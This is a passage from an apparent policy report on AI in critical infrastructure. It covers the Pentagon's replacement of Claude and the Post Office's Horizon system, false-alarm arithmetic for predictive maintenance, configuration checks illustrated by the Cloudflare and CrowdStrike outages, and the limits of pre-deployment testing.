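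On 10 September, 195 days after Hegseth's announcement, Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved. He said Maven had moved "months ago" and the rest was on course to move by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

If Michael's figure is roughly right, most of the work took about half the time Saunders had suggested for certification alone. One likely reason is that the Pentagon approves its own systems and could put these first. A power company that needs an outside regulator's approval can't do that. But Michael was defending a policy he had helped make, and he did not explain what the 90% measured. If it counted applications, the last tenth could easily have included the hardest ones.

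It is less clear whether the last tenth met the deadline. In *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, Toh and Mullins (2026) wrote on 26 October that the military was still struggling to remove Claude from critical systems, and that it was unclear whether it had found an adequate replacement. But the reports they link to for the struggle date from March, before most of the move took place, so they are weak evidence against Michael's account. The evidence suggests that the removal was largely complete within seven months, but it does not establish a firm end date.

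Opinions of the replacements vary. Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok far faster than either. In March a contractor had complained that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Both could be right, since the models changed a good deal in those six months. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home achieved as much as four hours on government systems. That official blamed the portal, where users couldn't build agents or connect the AI to their email, so the comparison is weak evidence about the models.

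The financial cost of replacement is harder to establish than the time it takes. In October, more than seven months after the order, the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026) still listed the difficulty and cost of switching models among the questions Congress might want to ask.

### Horizon at the Post Office

Post Office branches use a computer system called Horizon to record transactions and balance their accounts. ICL, a British computer company that belonged to Fujitsu, developed Horizon in the 1990s as part of a project to pay welfare benefits through post offices. The government cancelled the benefits part in 1999, but the Post Office went ahead with the accounting system. Self-employed sub-postmasters run most branches, and the Post Office made them pay for any shortfall that Horizon showed. Between 1999 and 2015, the Post Office and other prosecutors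 won more than 900 convictions in cases that relied on Horizon's figures.

Some of those shortfalls did not exist. In 2013 Second Sight, a firm of forensic accountants hired by the Post Office, reported that the Post Office knew of defects affecting 76 branches. The Post Office kept calling Horizon robust. In December 2019, in a case brought by 555 claimants, most of them sub-postmasters, the High Court judge Peter Fraser ruled that bugs in Horizon could cause false shortfalls and had done so many times. He found that the first version, in use until 2010, was not remotely robust, but considered the version introduced in 2017 much better.

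Until that judgment, the Post Office probably had stronger reasons than the cost of switching to keep Horizon. It denied that the system had a serious fault, and admitting one would have cast doubt on its prosecutions. It also collected the false shortfalls from sub-postmasters, so it bore little of the loss itself. This is an extreme form of the grid operator's problem in the earlier example, where customers bore losses that the operator didn't count. Here, the losses included prison and bankruptcy. Sir Wyn Williams, chair of the public inquiry, reported in July 2025 that there was a real possibility that 13 people had killed themselves because of the scandal.

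Replacing Horizon had proved difficult before the judgment. In the mid-2010s the Post Office chose IBM to provide a new branch system, then abandoned the plan and stayed with Fujitsu. A later project to move Horizon from Fujitsu's data centres to Amazon's cloud also failed. In 2021 the Post Office began to build its own replacement, New Branch IT, with a budget of about £180 million and a target of 2025. By 2024 the estimate had reached about £1.1 billion, completion had slipped to as late as 2030, and the government's projects authority rated the programme unachievable as it stood.

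The Post Office then gave up on building the whole system itself. In May 2025, more than five years after the court had confirmed Horizon's faults, it invited bids for work worth up to £492 million. The work included introducing a ready-made product and taking over Horizon from Fujitsu until that product was in place.

Every delay meant another payment to Fujitsu. Two one-year extensions, which ran to March 2025, cost about £95 million, and a third, to March 2026, cost about £41 million. In a YouGov survey for the inquiry in 2024, most of the roughly 1,000 sub-postmasters who responded said they had seen unexplained discrepancies since the start of 2020. An accounting system should make it possible to tell software errors from mistakes at the counter, but the survey can't show how many of these discrepancies came from Horizon and how many from such mistakes.

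### Where the costs arose

| Source of cost | Claude at the Pentagon | Horizon at the Post Office |
|---|---|---|
| The product itself | Rival models already existed; installing one took minutes | No product was ready to take over; the estimate for a new one reached £1.1 billion |
| Connected software | Parts of Maven to rebuild; prompts, workflows and agents to remake | Banking, bill payments, mail and accounts, in more than 11,000 branches |
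| Approval and checking | Recertification, with estimates of up to 18 months | Proof that the new accounts are right, for users with good reason to doubt them |
| People | New errors to learn; some staff delayed | Thousands of independent sub-postmasters to train |
| Working without it | Possible by hand for some tasks, but slow | No practical way to run the whole network on paper |
| Keeping the old system meanwhile | Claude stayed in use during the phase-out | About £136 million for three one-year extensions |

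The clearest difference, shown in the first row, is that the Pentagon could choose among several general-purpose models that all accept written instructions, while Horizon had grown around one organisation's business for two decades. AI in infrastructure includes both kinds of system. A language model that summarises repair manuals has many substitutes, but a model trained on one plant's sensor data may have none until somebody trains a replacement.

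Neither case comes with a breakdown of S like the invented one for the grid operator, so they can't confirm how much of the cost coding agents could remove. The Pentagon's experience suggests that the invented breakdown omits the cost of finding out where the system is in use. Coding agents could help with that search inside one company's software, but they probably couldn't have shortened the seven weeks that the Air Force took to issue a one-page order.

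The cases are also weaker evidence than they seem that early remedies are cheaper. Michael called relying on a single model a mistake, and a second model already approved for classified work would surely have shortened the removal, but nobody has estimated what approving one in 2024 would have cost. The rise from £180 million to £1.1 billion doesn't show how much acting earlier would have saved, because both figures are estimates for the same programme, made three years apart, and much of the increase may only mean that the first was too low.

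Two cases can't show what replacement typically takes either. Both are well known because they went badly or caused a public fight, while routine replacements, such as an operator changing its forecasting model over a weekend, don't make the news. The two cases also differ in several ways that are hard to separate. Horizon was older and custom-built, and its owner was short of money, while the Pentagon had a huge budget and an order from the president. Any of these differences could account for much of the gap between seven months and more than a decade.

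Neither system directly controlled physical equipment. Kahn described Claude at the Pentagon as closer to a chatbot on top of existing software, with no means of firing a weapon. If a model ran pumps or balanced a grid, its replacement would have to be safe from its first minute in control, and staff couldn't do the work in Excel during the switch.

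## Checking whether AI is needed, workable and possible to leave

Lock-in is easiest to avoid before an operator buys anything. In their December 2025 guidance, CISA and its partner agencies tell operators to ask whether AI is the right tool, and then to look at their data, suppliers, old equipment and capacity to maintain the system. The guidance is voluntary and covers every sector, so it is general. In April 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology announced plans for more specific guidance. In *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile*, Sheh and Stanley (2026) promise advice on legacy systems, resources and the trade-offs between competing techniques.

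CISA doesn't say which answers should end a project. A team could therefore find a serious problem at every step, record each one as a risk to manage, and go ahead anyway. In a stricter check, each question has an answer that stops the project, and a team that stops early can skip the remaining questions.

| Question | Result that stops the project |
|---|---|
| 1. Would established technology do? | A simpler method meets the need, or a correct warning would change nothing |
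| 2. Do the data exist? | The records hold too few failures to learn from, or too few alarms would be true |
| 3. Can the system meet timing limits and work with old equipment? | Answers would come too late, or collecting the data would slow the control network |
| 4. Can the operator maintain it? | Nobody could retrain or repair it, or the operator could not survive a large overrun |
| 5. Could the operator leave it? | An essential service would stop without it |

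### Would established technology do?

CISA illustrates its advice with a fictional operator that wants AI to predict failures of an industrial generator 30 days ahead. The system needs past sensor readings and maintenance records. Its data collection must use no more than 80% of the network's bandwidth, and it must rarely raise false alarms. Success means 25% less downtime, 15% lower maintenance costs and a 10% improvement in overall equipment effectiveness, a standard measure that combines availability, speed and quality.

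The simpler alternatives to AI here are a fixed limit on vibration or temperature, regular oil tests, a service after a set number of running hours, or a spare generator. A fair comparison assumes that staff carry out the simpler method properly, because almost any model will look good next to a neglected maintenance programme.

Sometimes a plant has little use for a prediction that equipment will fail. McKinsey's *Predictive maintenance the wrong solution to the right problem in chemicals* points out that two weeks' warning may not help a plant whose maintenance teams need months to plan a repair and find parts. If a pump stops, operators can often switch to a backup. Chemical plants also lose about twice as much output to planned shutdowns as to unplanned stoppages.

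The operator can use that last figure to check the 25% target. If the generator's downtime splits the same way, failures cause a third of it, so the model would have to eliminate three-quarters of the time lost to failures. If the model caught 90% of failures, each warning would have to save more than four-fifths of the usual delay. The operator can do this calculation from its own maintenance log before speaking to a vendor.

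### Do the data exist?

A plant may have an enormous archive of sensor readings but few records of failure. Suppose an operator has 20 generators, each with a 0.5% chance of failing in a given month. It would see about 1.2 failures a year, or about a dozen in ten years, probably with several different causes. CISA adds that old or proprietary systems make data harder to collect, and that rare safety-related events are difficult to capture.

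Engineers can train a model on few failures or none. *From PREVENTion to REACTion* (2025) trained a predictor only on data from normal operation, then tested it on naval equipment from the shipbuilder Fincantieri. The number of false alarms depended heavily on how far a reading had to stray from normal to trigger an alarm. *Cross-Asset Knowledge Transfer for Early Fault Detection of Data-Scarce Assets* (2026) instead transferred knowledge from machines with fault records to machines without them. With either method, the operator still needs some real failures to test whether the model detects them.

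### How many alarms would be true?

CISA tells operators to compare false alarms with the base rate, which is how often the event really happens. Its generator example doesn't make this comparison or give a number for "rare". A hypothetical calculation shows why that number matters.

Suppose a model checks 1,000 generators once a month, and 0.5% of them, or five, will fail that month. The model catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 5% of healthy generators. On average, it flags 4.5 of the five that will fail and about 50 of the 995 healthy ones. Only about 8% of these roughly 54 alarms are correct.

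The general formula appears in *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026). If p is the share of machines that will fail, c the share of failures caught and f the share of healthy machines wrongly flagged, the share of alarms that are true is

P = (p × c) / (p × c + (1 − p) × f)

Catching every failure (c = 100%) raises P only to 9%, because the healthy machines still produce 50 false alarms. To raise P further, the operator has to lower f.

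| Healthy machines wrongly flagged each month | False alarms per 1,000 generators | True alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | 4.5 | 8% |
| 1% | 10 | 4.5 | 31% |
| 0.45% | 4.5 | 4.5 | 50% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 4.5 | 82% |

A vendor's 5% false-alarm rate also means little unless the vendor states the period it covers. If the model checked every generator daily and wrongly flagged 5% of healthy ones each day, with independent errors, about 79% of healthy generators would have at least one false alarm within 30 days.

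Whether 8% is good enough depends on what the alarms cost. "Cross-Asset Knowledge Transfer for Early Fault Detection of Data-Scarce Assets" includes a simple cost model. Let k be the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a missed failure. The expected cost for each failing machine, measured in missed failures, is

C = k × c × (1 − P) / P + (1 − c)

Without a model, the operator misses every failure and C is 1. In the generator example, C is about 10k + 0.1, so the model lowers C only if a false alarm costs less than about one-eleventh as much as a missed failure.

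For computer-controlled machine tools, *A Benchmark of Causal vs. Correlation AI for Predictive Maintenance* (2025) uses costs of $25,000 for a missed failure and $500 for a false alarm, so k is 0.02 and C is about 0.3. The model would cut losses by 70% even though 92% of its alarms were false. But if every alarm meant taking a generator out of service for a $5,000 inspection, C would be about 2.1, and the model would cost the operator about twice as much as having no model. Reducing f to 0.45% would lower C to 0.28.

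The formula slightly overstates the model's benefit, because it assumes that true alarms cost nothing and that staff act on all of them. Staff who get eleven false alarms for every true one may ignore some of both. If they inspected only a third of the flagged machines, chosen more or less at random, the 70% saving would shrink to 23%. For a generator that a hospital or a waterworks relies on, it seems sensible to require that at least half the alarms be true, which means f should be no higher than about 0.45%.

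McKinsey's *Establishing the right analytics-based maintenance strategy* describes a real case in which a manufacturer's equipment needed about four services a year, at around $1,500 each. The manufacturer's model predicted about a quarter of breakdowns and saved more than 10% on each, and management expected to save over $1 million a year. But savings of roughly $150 per correct prediction can't cover many unnecessary visits. The false-positive rate was about 10%, which, according to Reliamag's *Predictive Maintenance ROI Benchmarks*, cancelled out the savings.

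A false-alarm rate of 5% is realistic for current tools, but 0.45% may be hard to reach. *Agent-based Condition Monitoring Assistance with Multimodal Industrial Database Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) reports one false alarm in 20 tests of a prototype agent on mostly healthy signals, and calls this significantly better than existing systems. Twenty tests are far too few to establish a rate below 1%, so that has to be done at the testing stage.

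Raising the alarm threshold is the usual way to reduce false alarms, but it also loses some true ones. *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* (2026) describes a month-long deployment on more than 10,000 GPUs, the processors that run AI. Each alarm triggered costly work, so the engineers chose the threshold that gave the highest share of true alarms while still catching a minimum share of failures. The paper reports what share of alarms were true but not what share of failures were caught, because the total number of failures was confidential. A buyer needs both numbers. If the generator model caught only 60% of failures, f would have to fall to 0.3% for half its alarms to be true.

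### Timing and old equipment

CISA notes that timing limits vary greatly between sectors and matter more when the AI takes part in control. A warning given 30 days ahead can arrive an hour late without harm, but a model that helps balance electrical load may have only a fraction of a second to respond. CISA also prefers designs that push data out of the operational technology (OT) network, so that the AI has no permanent way in. This suits a system that only gives advice. A model that sends commands back needs a route into the network, which the operator has to secure and measure for delay.

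Many older plants have equipment with little computing power and no standard data format, and their networks can be slow. Suppose a generator has 30 vibration sensors, each taking 20,000 readings a second at 16 bits per reading. Together they produce 9.6 million bits a second, or 96% of the capacity of an old 10-megabit link, which exceeds the 80% limit in CISA's example. A small computer beside the generator could send summaries instead, but the model would then have to work from them.

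The 80% limit is loose if it applies only to the AI's data, because all other messages, including control commands, would have to share the remaining 20%. A limit on total peak traffic would be safer.

Some OT devices now come with AI built in, and some of these need an internet connection to work. CISA advises buyers to ask whether the product can run on site without the vendor's cloud, and to specify when the operator can turn off the AI features. If the vendor allows neither, the operator probably won't be able to stop using the AI once the device is deployed.

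### Maintenance and the risk of a large overrun

A model becomes less accurate as the plant around it changes, so somebody has to notice the decline and retrain it. CISA asks operators to consider their current capacity for this work and the extra hardware, software and security the AI would need. A small water company may have nobody who can retrain the model. It can pay the vendor to do it, but each year of that arrangement leaves more of the knowledge with the vendor and raises S, the cost of switching. Staff also have to know when to distrust an output, and CISA suggests training them to check it against other sensors or against what they can see and hear themselves.

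The budget for all this can also be far too low. Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2011), in *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier than You Think*, examined 1,471 IT projects, mostly at American public agencies. The average cost overrun was 27%. But one in six projects went over budget by an average of 200% and over schedule by almost 70%.

*The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022), a later study by the same group, found a similar pattern when it compared estimated and actual costs for 4,677 projects. The median project cost what had been estimated, but the mean cost was 1.8 times the estimate because a minority went far over. *Why do large projects go over budget?*, in strategy+business, gives more recent figures from Flyvbjerg, which show that 18% of IT projects overrun by more than 50%, and that those projects overrun by 447% on average. The estimate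 for the Post Office's programme to replace Horizon rose about sixfold, which put it on course to join that group.

Data projects may be more prone to large overruns than most IT projects. *Overspend?* (Budzier and Flyvbjerg, 2013) found overruns above 25% in 18% of all public-sector IT projects, but in 41% of data management projects. Data management is probably the closest category to an AI system that starts with years of sensor records.

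Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2026), in *The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk*, compared 23 types of project and found the most extreme cost overruns in IT. In their fitted model, very large overruns are likely enough that the mean is infinite. The average of past overruns therefore never converges on a stable value, however many projects an analyst adds, and is a poor basis for a contingency fund. Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggest that the extreme overruns arise because IT components depend on one another, so that a problem in one causes problems in others. Their computer simulation shows that this could produce the pattern, but not that it did.

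These studies share authors and probably some data, so they are not independent confirmations. The projects in the 2022 study finished between 2002 and 2014, long before coding agents, which may well have changed the typical cost. The study also leaves out abandoned projects, which makes the results look better than they were. Still, AI does not obviously remove the dependence between components, and the earlier evidence on entanglement suggests it could make that dependence worse.

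Flyvbjerg and Budzier propose a stress test of whether a company could survive if its biggest technology project went 400% over budget and delivered only 25% to 50% of the expected benefits. For a £2 million generator project, the company would spend £10 million and get at most half the expected benefit. A large power company could absorb this, but a small one might not be able to. Replacing a system is also an IT project, so an operator should apply the same test to its estimate of S.

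### Could the operator leave?

CISA wants operators to plan how they would bypass or replace an AI system, but it includes this in the failsafe procedures, which come after the business case. The generator example has no requirement about being able to stop using the AI system. By the time an operator writes its failsafe procedures, it may already have chosen a product that it can't operate without.

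Shelby's framework provides a way to ask the question earlier. It defines four tiers by combining the three classes described above (substitutable, degradable and irreducible) with criticality, which is how badly losing the AI would damage an important service.

| | Substitutable | Degradable | Irreducible |
|---|---|---|---|
| High criticality | Tier 2: rehearse the fallback | Tier 2: rehearse the fallback | Tier 1: plan an exit, inform the board, work to make it replaceable |
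| Low criticality | Tier 4: ordinary monitoring | Not in Shelby's list of tiers; Tier 4 seems closest | Tier 3: contain it, and watch for new uses that make it critical |

In Shelby's payment-monitoring example, the learned model moves from Tier 2 to Tier 1 if the firm scraps its old rules engine and no other path without AI remains. One remedy is to maintain a set of fallback rules. Somebody has to update those rules as criminals change their methods, and the AI's business case should include that cost from the start. If the AI is worth buying only when the firm scraps the rules engine, the project should stop.

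The generator operator faces a similar temptation. Its model is degradable as long as a crew can go back to regular inspections. But the project has to cut maintenance costs by 15%, and dismissing that crew is an obvious way to do it.

Shelby would let a firm keep a Tier 1 dependency if it manages the risk openly. That is reasonable for a system already in service, because removing it has its own dangers. A stricter rule makes sense before deployment, because the operator still has the old method and would lose only the expected benefits by rejecting the system.

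Existing outsourcing suggests that many operators of critical services would find it difficult to leave an AI provider. At the large banks that the European Central Bank (ECB) supervises, 82% of the critical functions outsourced to external providers are difficult or impossible to move to another provider, according to *Outsourcing trends in the banking sector* (ECB, 2025). Of those, 95% are also difficult or impossible to take back in-house. Most are difficult rather than impossible, since an earlier ECB analysis (2024) classed only 5% of critical external contracts as impossible to substitute and 20% as impossible to take back. These figures cover all outsourcing, not just AI.

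The matrix is qualitative, and nobody appears to have tested whether it predicts which firms cope with losing an AI system. Shelby applies it only to invented examples and acknowledges that the boundaries between tiers are asserted rather than measured. A substitutable dependency needs an alternative within "acceptable effort and time", and two assessors could easily disagree about what is acceptable. Tier 2 also combines services that can switch to manual operation immediately with services that need a new supplier. An operator can fix much of this by recording how many hours the service can run without each AI component and how many days a replacement would take. If replacing a component would take longer than the service can run without it, a contractual right to leave won't keep the service running.

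### The bias towards approval

People who run feasibility studies often want the project to go ahead. A manager has proposed it, a vendor hopes to sell it, and the staff who would lose their jobs may not be consulted. The answers to the five questions may therefore be biased toward going ahead.

The evidence for this is indirect. Flyvbjerg and colleagues found in 2022 that organisations negotiated IT budgets internally and typically included a contingency of no more than 15%, far less than the worst overruns. Their 2026 study suggests, but doesn't prove, that hasty "think-fast" decisions are one cause of extreme costs. But the median project came in on budget, and overruns were about as common as underruns. If sponsors routinely lowered their estimates to win approval, most projects should have overrun. Sponsors may exaggerate benefits more than they understate costs, but this can't be checked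 from these figures.

One partial remedy is reference class forecasting, in which planners start from the results of similar projects elsewhere instead of their own plan. Flyvbjerg and Budzier reported in 2011 that Britain and Denmark required it for big public projects. The method works less well for AI in control systems because so few comparable projects have finished. Before seeing a vendor's demonstration, operators can also decide which results would make them stop the project, and give the decision to someone whose budget and reputation don't depend on its approval.

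That person should also have to justify rejecting a model. If they rejected one that met the 0.45% limit, about four or five failures a month among the 1,000 generators would come without the warning the model could have given.

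## Setting and checking the configuration

The configuration is the group of settings that fit a general product to an operator's own site: versions, prompts, thresholds, permissions, data connections and limits. Engineers can change many of these in seconds without touching the underlying software, and organisations often check such changes less carefully than new code. This weaker checking contributed to two very large outages, at the security company CrowdStrike in 2024 and the internet company Cloudflare in 2025.

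### What an operator has to set

The examples in the table come from a hypothetical waterworks whose AI system forecasts demand and adjusts the pumps.

| Setting | Typical error | Check that finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The supplier updates a model that it hosts, and the forecasts shift | Record the exact version; after any change, rerun a fixed set of past cases and compare the results |
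| Prompts | Instructions copied from another plant mention a valve that this one lacks | Compare every device in the prompt with the site's equipment list |
| Data mappings and units | A sensor reports feet, but the model expects metres | Measure the tank by hand and compare the result with the number that reaches the model |
| Alarm thresholds | Engineers retrain the model but keep the old threshold, so alarms become too frequent | Replay a month of past readings and count the alarms |
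| Permissions | A system meant only to give advice can also send commands | Log in as the AI on a test copy, try a forbidden command and confirm that it fails |
| Limits on commands | The maximum pump speed suits the new pipes but could burst the old ones | Have a pipe engineer review the limits, then send commands just beyond each one |
| Conditions for handing back control | The AI hands over when a sensor goes silent, but not when its reading freezes | Freeze each reading on a test copy and time the handover |

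CISA recommends some of these settings, including safe operating bounds and thresholds for returning to a system without AI, but leaves the numbers to the operator. It also advises operators to log the AI's actions under a separate identity, so that investigators can tell them apart from those of an employee or another machine.

The settings also depend on one another. If engineers restore an old model after a fault but keep the new alarm threshold, they create an untested combination. It is safer to save all the settings as one numbered version and restore them together.

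### Checking the values

Schema validation checks the form of the data, such as whether a file has the right number of fields and whether each holds the expected type, such as a number, date or text. Range validation checks that each value lies within set limits. A program can run both checks whenever a file or reading arrives, but a wrong value within the limits can still pass.

Suppose the waterworks has a tank 5 metres deep. A contractor fits a new sensor that reports in feet, while the AI still reads the numbers as metres. A range check rejects anything above 5. With 4 metres of water, the sensor sends 13.1 and the check rejects it. With 1.2 metres, the sensor sends 3.9 and the check accepts it. The AI then treats a tank that is about a quarter full as more than three-quarters full, and leaves the pump off. The range check misses the error whenever the water is below about 1.5 metres,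 which is when it is most dangerous. A schema that required a unit with every reading would catch the error at any depth, as long as the sensor labelled its readings correctly.

Engineers should also test the system with bad inputs, such as a missing field, a word in place of a number, or a file ten times the usual size. Fuzz testing automates this by generating large numbers of malformed inputs. These tests show whether the system rejects bad data and what it does next, which matters because a pump controller that rejects a bad file and then crashes still fails to protect the water supply.

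### Containing a bad change

A staging copy has the same software and settings as the live system but no control over real equipment. CISA suggests starting on simple test systems and then moving to more realistic ones with actual hardware. Even a good copy differs from the plant, so the next step is to release the change to a small group first. A vendor might begin with a few customers, and a waterworks with twelve pumps might begin with one.

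Automatic rollback restores the previous version if monitoring detects trouble. The team must define trouble in advance, for example as more than two rejected readings in an hour. This works well for faults that appear quickly, but a fault that appears only in a hard frost will go undetected during a June release, however carefully the team widens the group.

The last protection is an independent limiter, a simple device or program between the AI and the equipment. It blocks unsafe commands whatever the model outputs. At the waterworks, it might block any command to start the pump when the water in the tank is deeper than 4.8 metres. The limiter needs its own sensor. If it used the faulty one, which reports 1.5 metres of water as 4.9, it would stop the pump from filling a nearly empty tank.

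A limiter that only blocks commands also can't help when the AI fails to send a command that is needed. The waterworks would need a float switch as well, to start the pump when the water level is low without waiting for the AI.

### Cloudflare, 18 November 2025

Cloudflare carries traffic for many websites and filters out attacks. One of its products uses a machine-learning model to estimate whether each request comes from a person or a bot. The model relies on a "feature file", a list of the traits it should consider, which Cloudflare's systems rebuilt every five minutes and sent to the whole network. Cloudflare (2025) published this sequence of events on the day of the outage (times are UTC):

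1. At 11:05, engineers changed the permissions on the database that produced the file, as part of work to make it more secure and reliable.
2. The program that built the file did not specify which part of the database it wanted. With the new permissions, it received duplicate entries.
3. The model normally used about 60 features. The new file contained more than 200, which was the most that the software on Cloudflare's servers could accept.
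4. That software had no way to handle the error and failed. By 11:28, visitors to customers' websites were getting error pages.
5. Only part of the database had the new permissions, so good and bad files alternated and the network kept recovering and failing again. Engineers suspected an attack, partly because Cloudflare's separately hosted status page happened to fail too.
6. At 14:24 they stopped sending out new files, and by 14:30 an older file had restored most traffic. The remaining services recovered by 17:06.

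A range check on the number of features before the file left the database system would have caught the fault. Cloudflare had a limit of 200, but it was inside the software that crashed on reaching it. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), a plan that followed the outage, acknowledges that a set of validated defaults would have let traffic through, with somewhat less accurate bot detection.

Engineers released the permissions change to the database in stages, but this did not contain the damage because a bad file from any updated part of the database went to every server. A staged release therefore has to cover the changed system's output as well as the change itself.

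Some customers were still on an older version of Cloudflare's software, which kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero, so websites that blocked suspected bots would have turned away many real visitors. In a control system, a failure like this could be more dangerous than a crash, because staff would have no obvious reason to take over.

Cloudflare finished its repairs in May 2026 and now releases most configuration changes in stages, with automatic rollback. If the bot detector receives a file it can't read, it keeps using the previous one, and if that is unavailable it lets traffic through. Using the previous file suits bot detection because an hour-old list of features is probably almost as good as a new one. A pump controller without fresh data should instead hand over to staff or simpler automation, because an hour-old tank level could be badly wrong.

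### CrowdStrike, 19 July 2024

CrowdStrike's Falcon software runs deep inside the operating system of customers' computers and watches for attacks. As CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains, the company released new versions of the software in stages, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. It also sent out configuration data that described new attack patterns, but these updates were not staged and customers could not delay them. The data were separate from Falcon's AI models, so this was not an AI failure. But the vendor of an AI product could easily send out new thresholds or prompts in the same way, so a buyer should ask what the vendor can change without its approval.

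CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a miscount. In February 2024 the company introduced a new type of attack pattern with 21 fields, but the software that used it supplied only 20 values. The automated tests did not reveal the mismatch, because they all had a wildcard in the last field. A wildcard matches anything, so the software never had to look for the missing value. CrowdStrike then released four patterns without trouble, and none used the last field either.

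At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike released a pattern that required its Falcon software to read a 21st value. The program that checked new patterns also assumed there would be 21 values, so it approved the pattern. On customers' computers the list had only 20, and Windows crashed when Falcon tried to read past the end of it.

Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of Windows machines. Many of those devices belonged to organisations that run critical services. The outage grounded flights and disrupted banks and hospitals, according to ABC News' *Crowdstrike blames update for letting bad data slip through*. Fortune (2024) reported that Delta Air Lines put its losses at more than $500 million.

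CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. This protected computers that had not yet received it but did not repair the ones that had crashed. The number of Windows machines running Falcon did not return to about 99% of its earlier level until 29 July. Rollback helps only if the affected machine can still receive the old version, so an AI controller needs a way to restore its previous settings even when the AI software won't start.

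A schema check comparing the 21 fields with the 20 values would have caught the error before CrowdStrike released the software. The company wrote such a check on the day of the outage. Tests that put a specific value in each field would also have caught the error.

Both checks are much easier to think of afterwards, but a staged release would have limited the damage without anybody having to predict the fault. If CrowdStrike had started with 1% of the affected machines and watched them, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. CrowdStrike had relied partly on the success of the four earlier patterns, which was weak evidence because none of them tested the faulty field.

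### A forecast of national shutdown

Gartner (2026), a consultancy, predicts that misconfigured AI will shut down national critical infrastructure in a G20 country by 2028. Its announcement gives no probability and no data on past incidents, and does not define how large or long a shutdown would have to be to count. The full report is available to clients.

Gartner publicly supports the forecast with a hypothetical example in which a power grid's model misclassifies ordinary demand as instability and cuts power to whole regions. It also argues that modern models are so opaque that even their developers can't always predict what a small configuration change will do.

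The Cloudflare and CrowdStrike outages support part of this, since in each case one bad file stopped services around the world. They offer little support for the argument about opacity, because both failures occurred in ordinary software and Cloudflare was able to explain its own within a day. Opacity is a more plausible problem for less noticeable errors, such as a new prompt that makes a model recommend switching off a power line slightly too often.

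The date has no good basis, but Gartner's advice does not depend on it. Gartner recommends an override that only authorised staff can use, monitoring with rollback, and a full-scale "digital twin", a detailed simulation for testing changes. A small water company probably can't afford the simulation, but it could keep a staging copy of its control software.

### When a change can't wait

These checks take time, and a security patch may be urgent. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, Associated Press, 2026) describes a series of failures in November 2026 at organisations including Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the US Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency. The aviation failure stopped departures across the country for more than four hours.

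The US government said it had "zero" indication that the outages were linked or that attackers had caused them. Nobody in the article directly attributes any of the outages to an AI system's mistake, although only Microsoft explicitly ruled AI out. AI is indirectly connected, because AI tools are finding many security flaws that organisations are hurrying to patch. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said systems at the NSA had failed to restart after such patching, but the NSA described the work as scheduled routine maintenance.

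More time does not guarantee a safe change either. Microsoft traced its outage partly to a hidden defect in a network fix it had begun rolling out over the summer.

The reason for haste is real, because attackers can study a patch to find the flaw it repairs, and Google has reported that some now use language models to do so. Let h be the daily chance of an attack through the unpatched flaw, and H the damage it would do. Let B be the damage if the patch itself causes an outage, and Δb the amount by which another day of testing lowers the chance of that. The extra day is worthwhile when

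Δb × B > h × H

Suppose a waterworks faces a 0.1% daily chance of a £10 million attack, so each day of delay costs £10,000 on average. An untested patch has a 2% chance of causing a £1 million outage, an expected loss of £20,000. If a day of testing on the staging copy catches three-quarters of bad patches, it saves £15,000 and is worth the delay. A second day that catches half of the rest saves only £2,500, so the operator should install the patch after one day. If attackers are already exploiting the flaw and the daily chance of an attack doubles, even the first day of testing costs more than it saves.

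An operator in that position has to rely on protections that cause little or no delay, such as schema and range checks, rollback, and the limiter. It can also lower h by disconnecting the vulnerable system from the internet during testing.

Cloudflare had another outage on 5 December 2025, less than three weeks after the first, while it was protecting customers from a newly discovered flaw in React, a widely used web framework. According to Cloudflare (2025), engineers released the main change gradually but found that an internal testing tool did not support it. The tool had no effect on customers' traffic, so they turned it off through a system that reached every server within seconds.

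Cloudflare used a kill switch, a control for quickly disabling a faulty rule. The switch had worked several times before, but nobody had applied it to this type of rule. It exposed a bug that had been in the code for years, and customers whose sites accounted for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic were affected for 25 minutes. An operator should therefore test its emergency controls on the staging copy before an emergency, using every kind of setting the controls may have to turn off.

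## Testing what can be shown before deployment

Once the configuration is right, the operator still needs to know how often the AI will be wrong. Tests can expose many faults before the AI controls anything. They can also establish an upper bound on its failure rate, but that bound is often much higher than the job allows.

### Four tests before the AI takes control

| Test | Readings | Control hardware | Do the AI's choices affect what happens next? |
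|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of past data | Real, from the archive | None | No |
| Simulation | Simulated | Simulated | Yes, in the simulation |
| Real controllers, simulated plant | Simulated | Real | Yes, in the simulation |
| Shadow mode | Real and live | Real | No |

In a replay, engineers feed the AI stored readings and compare its outputs with what happened. A waterworks could run ten years of records through its system in an afternoon, including the worst winters. This is the easiest way to find gross errors, as long as nobody trained the model on the same records.

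Replay works better for a demand forecast than for a pump command, because the forecast would not have changed how much water people used. If staff started the pump at 3 a.m. and the AI would have waited until 4, the archive has no record of how far the tank would have fallen. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes the same problem in a driverless car's safety monitor. A safe outcome after the monitor brakes doesn't prove that the car needed to brake. Analysts have to use a model to estimate what would have happened without braking, and the model may be wrong. Maintenance records have a similar gap. If a crew replaced a worn bearing, nobody knows whether it would have failed that month, so an alarm can't be judged correct or false.

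Salako and Muhammad show that if a failure log doesn't separate false alarms from missed alarms, an assessor can draw dangerously optimistic conclusions from it, even when trying to be cautious.

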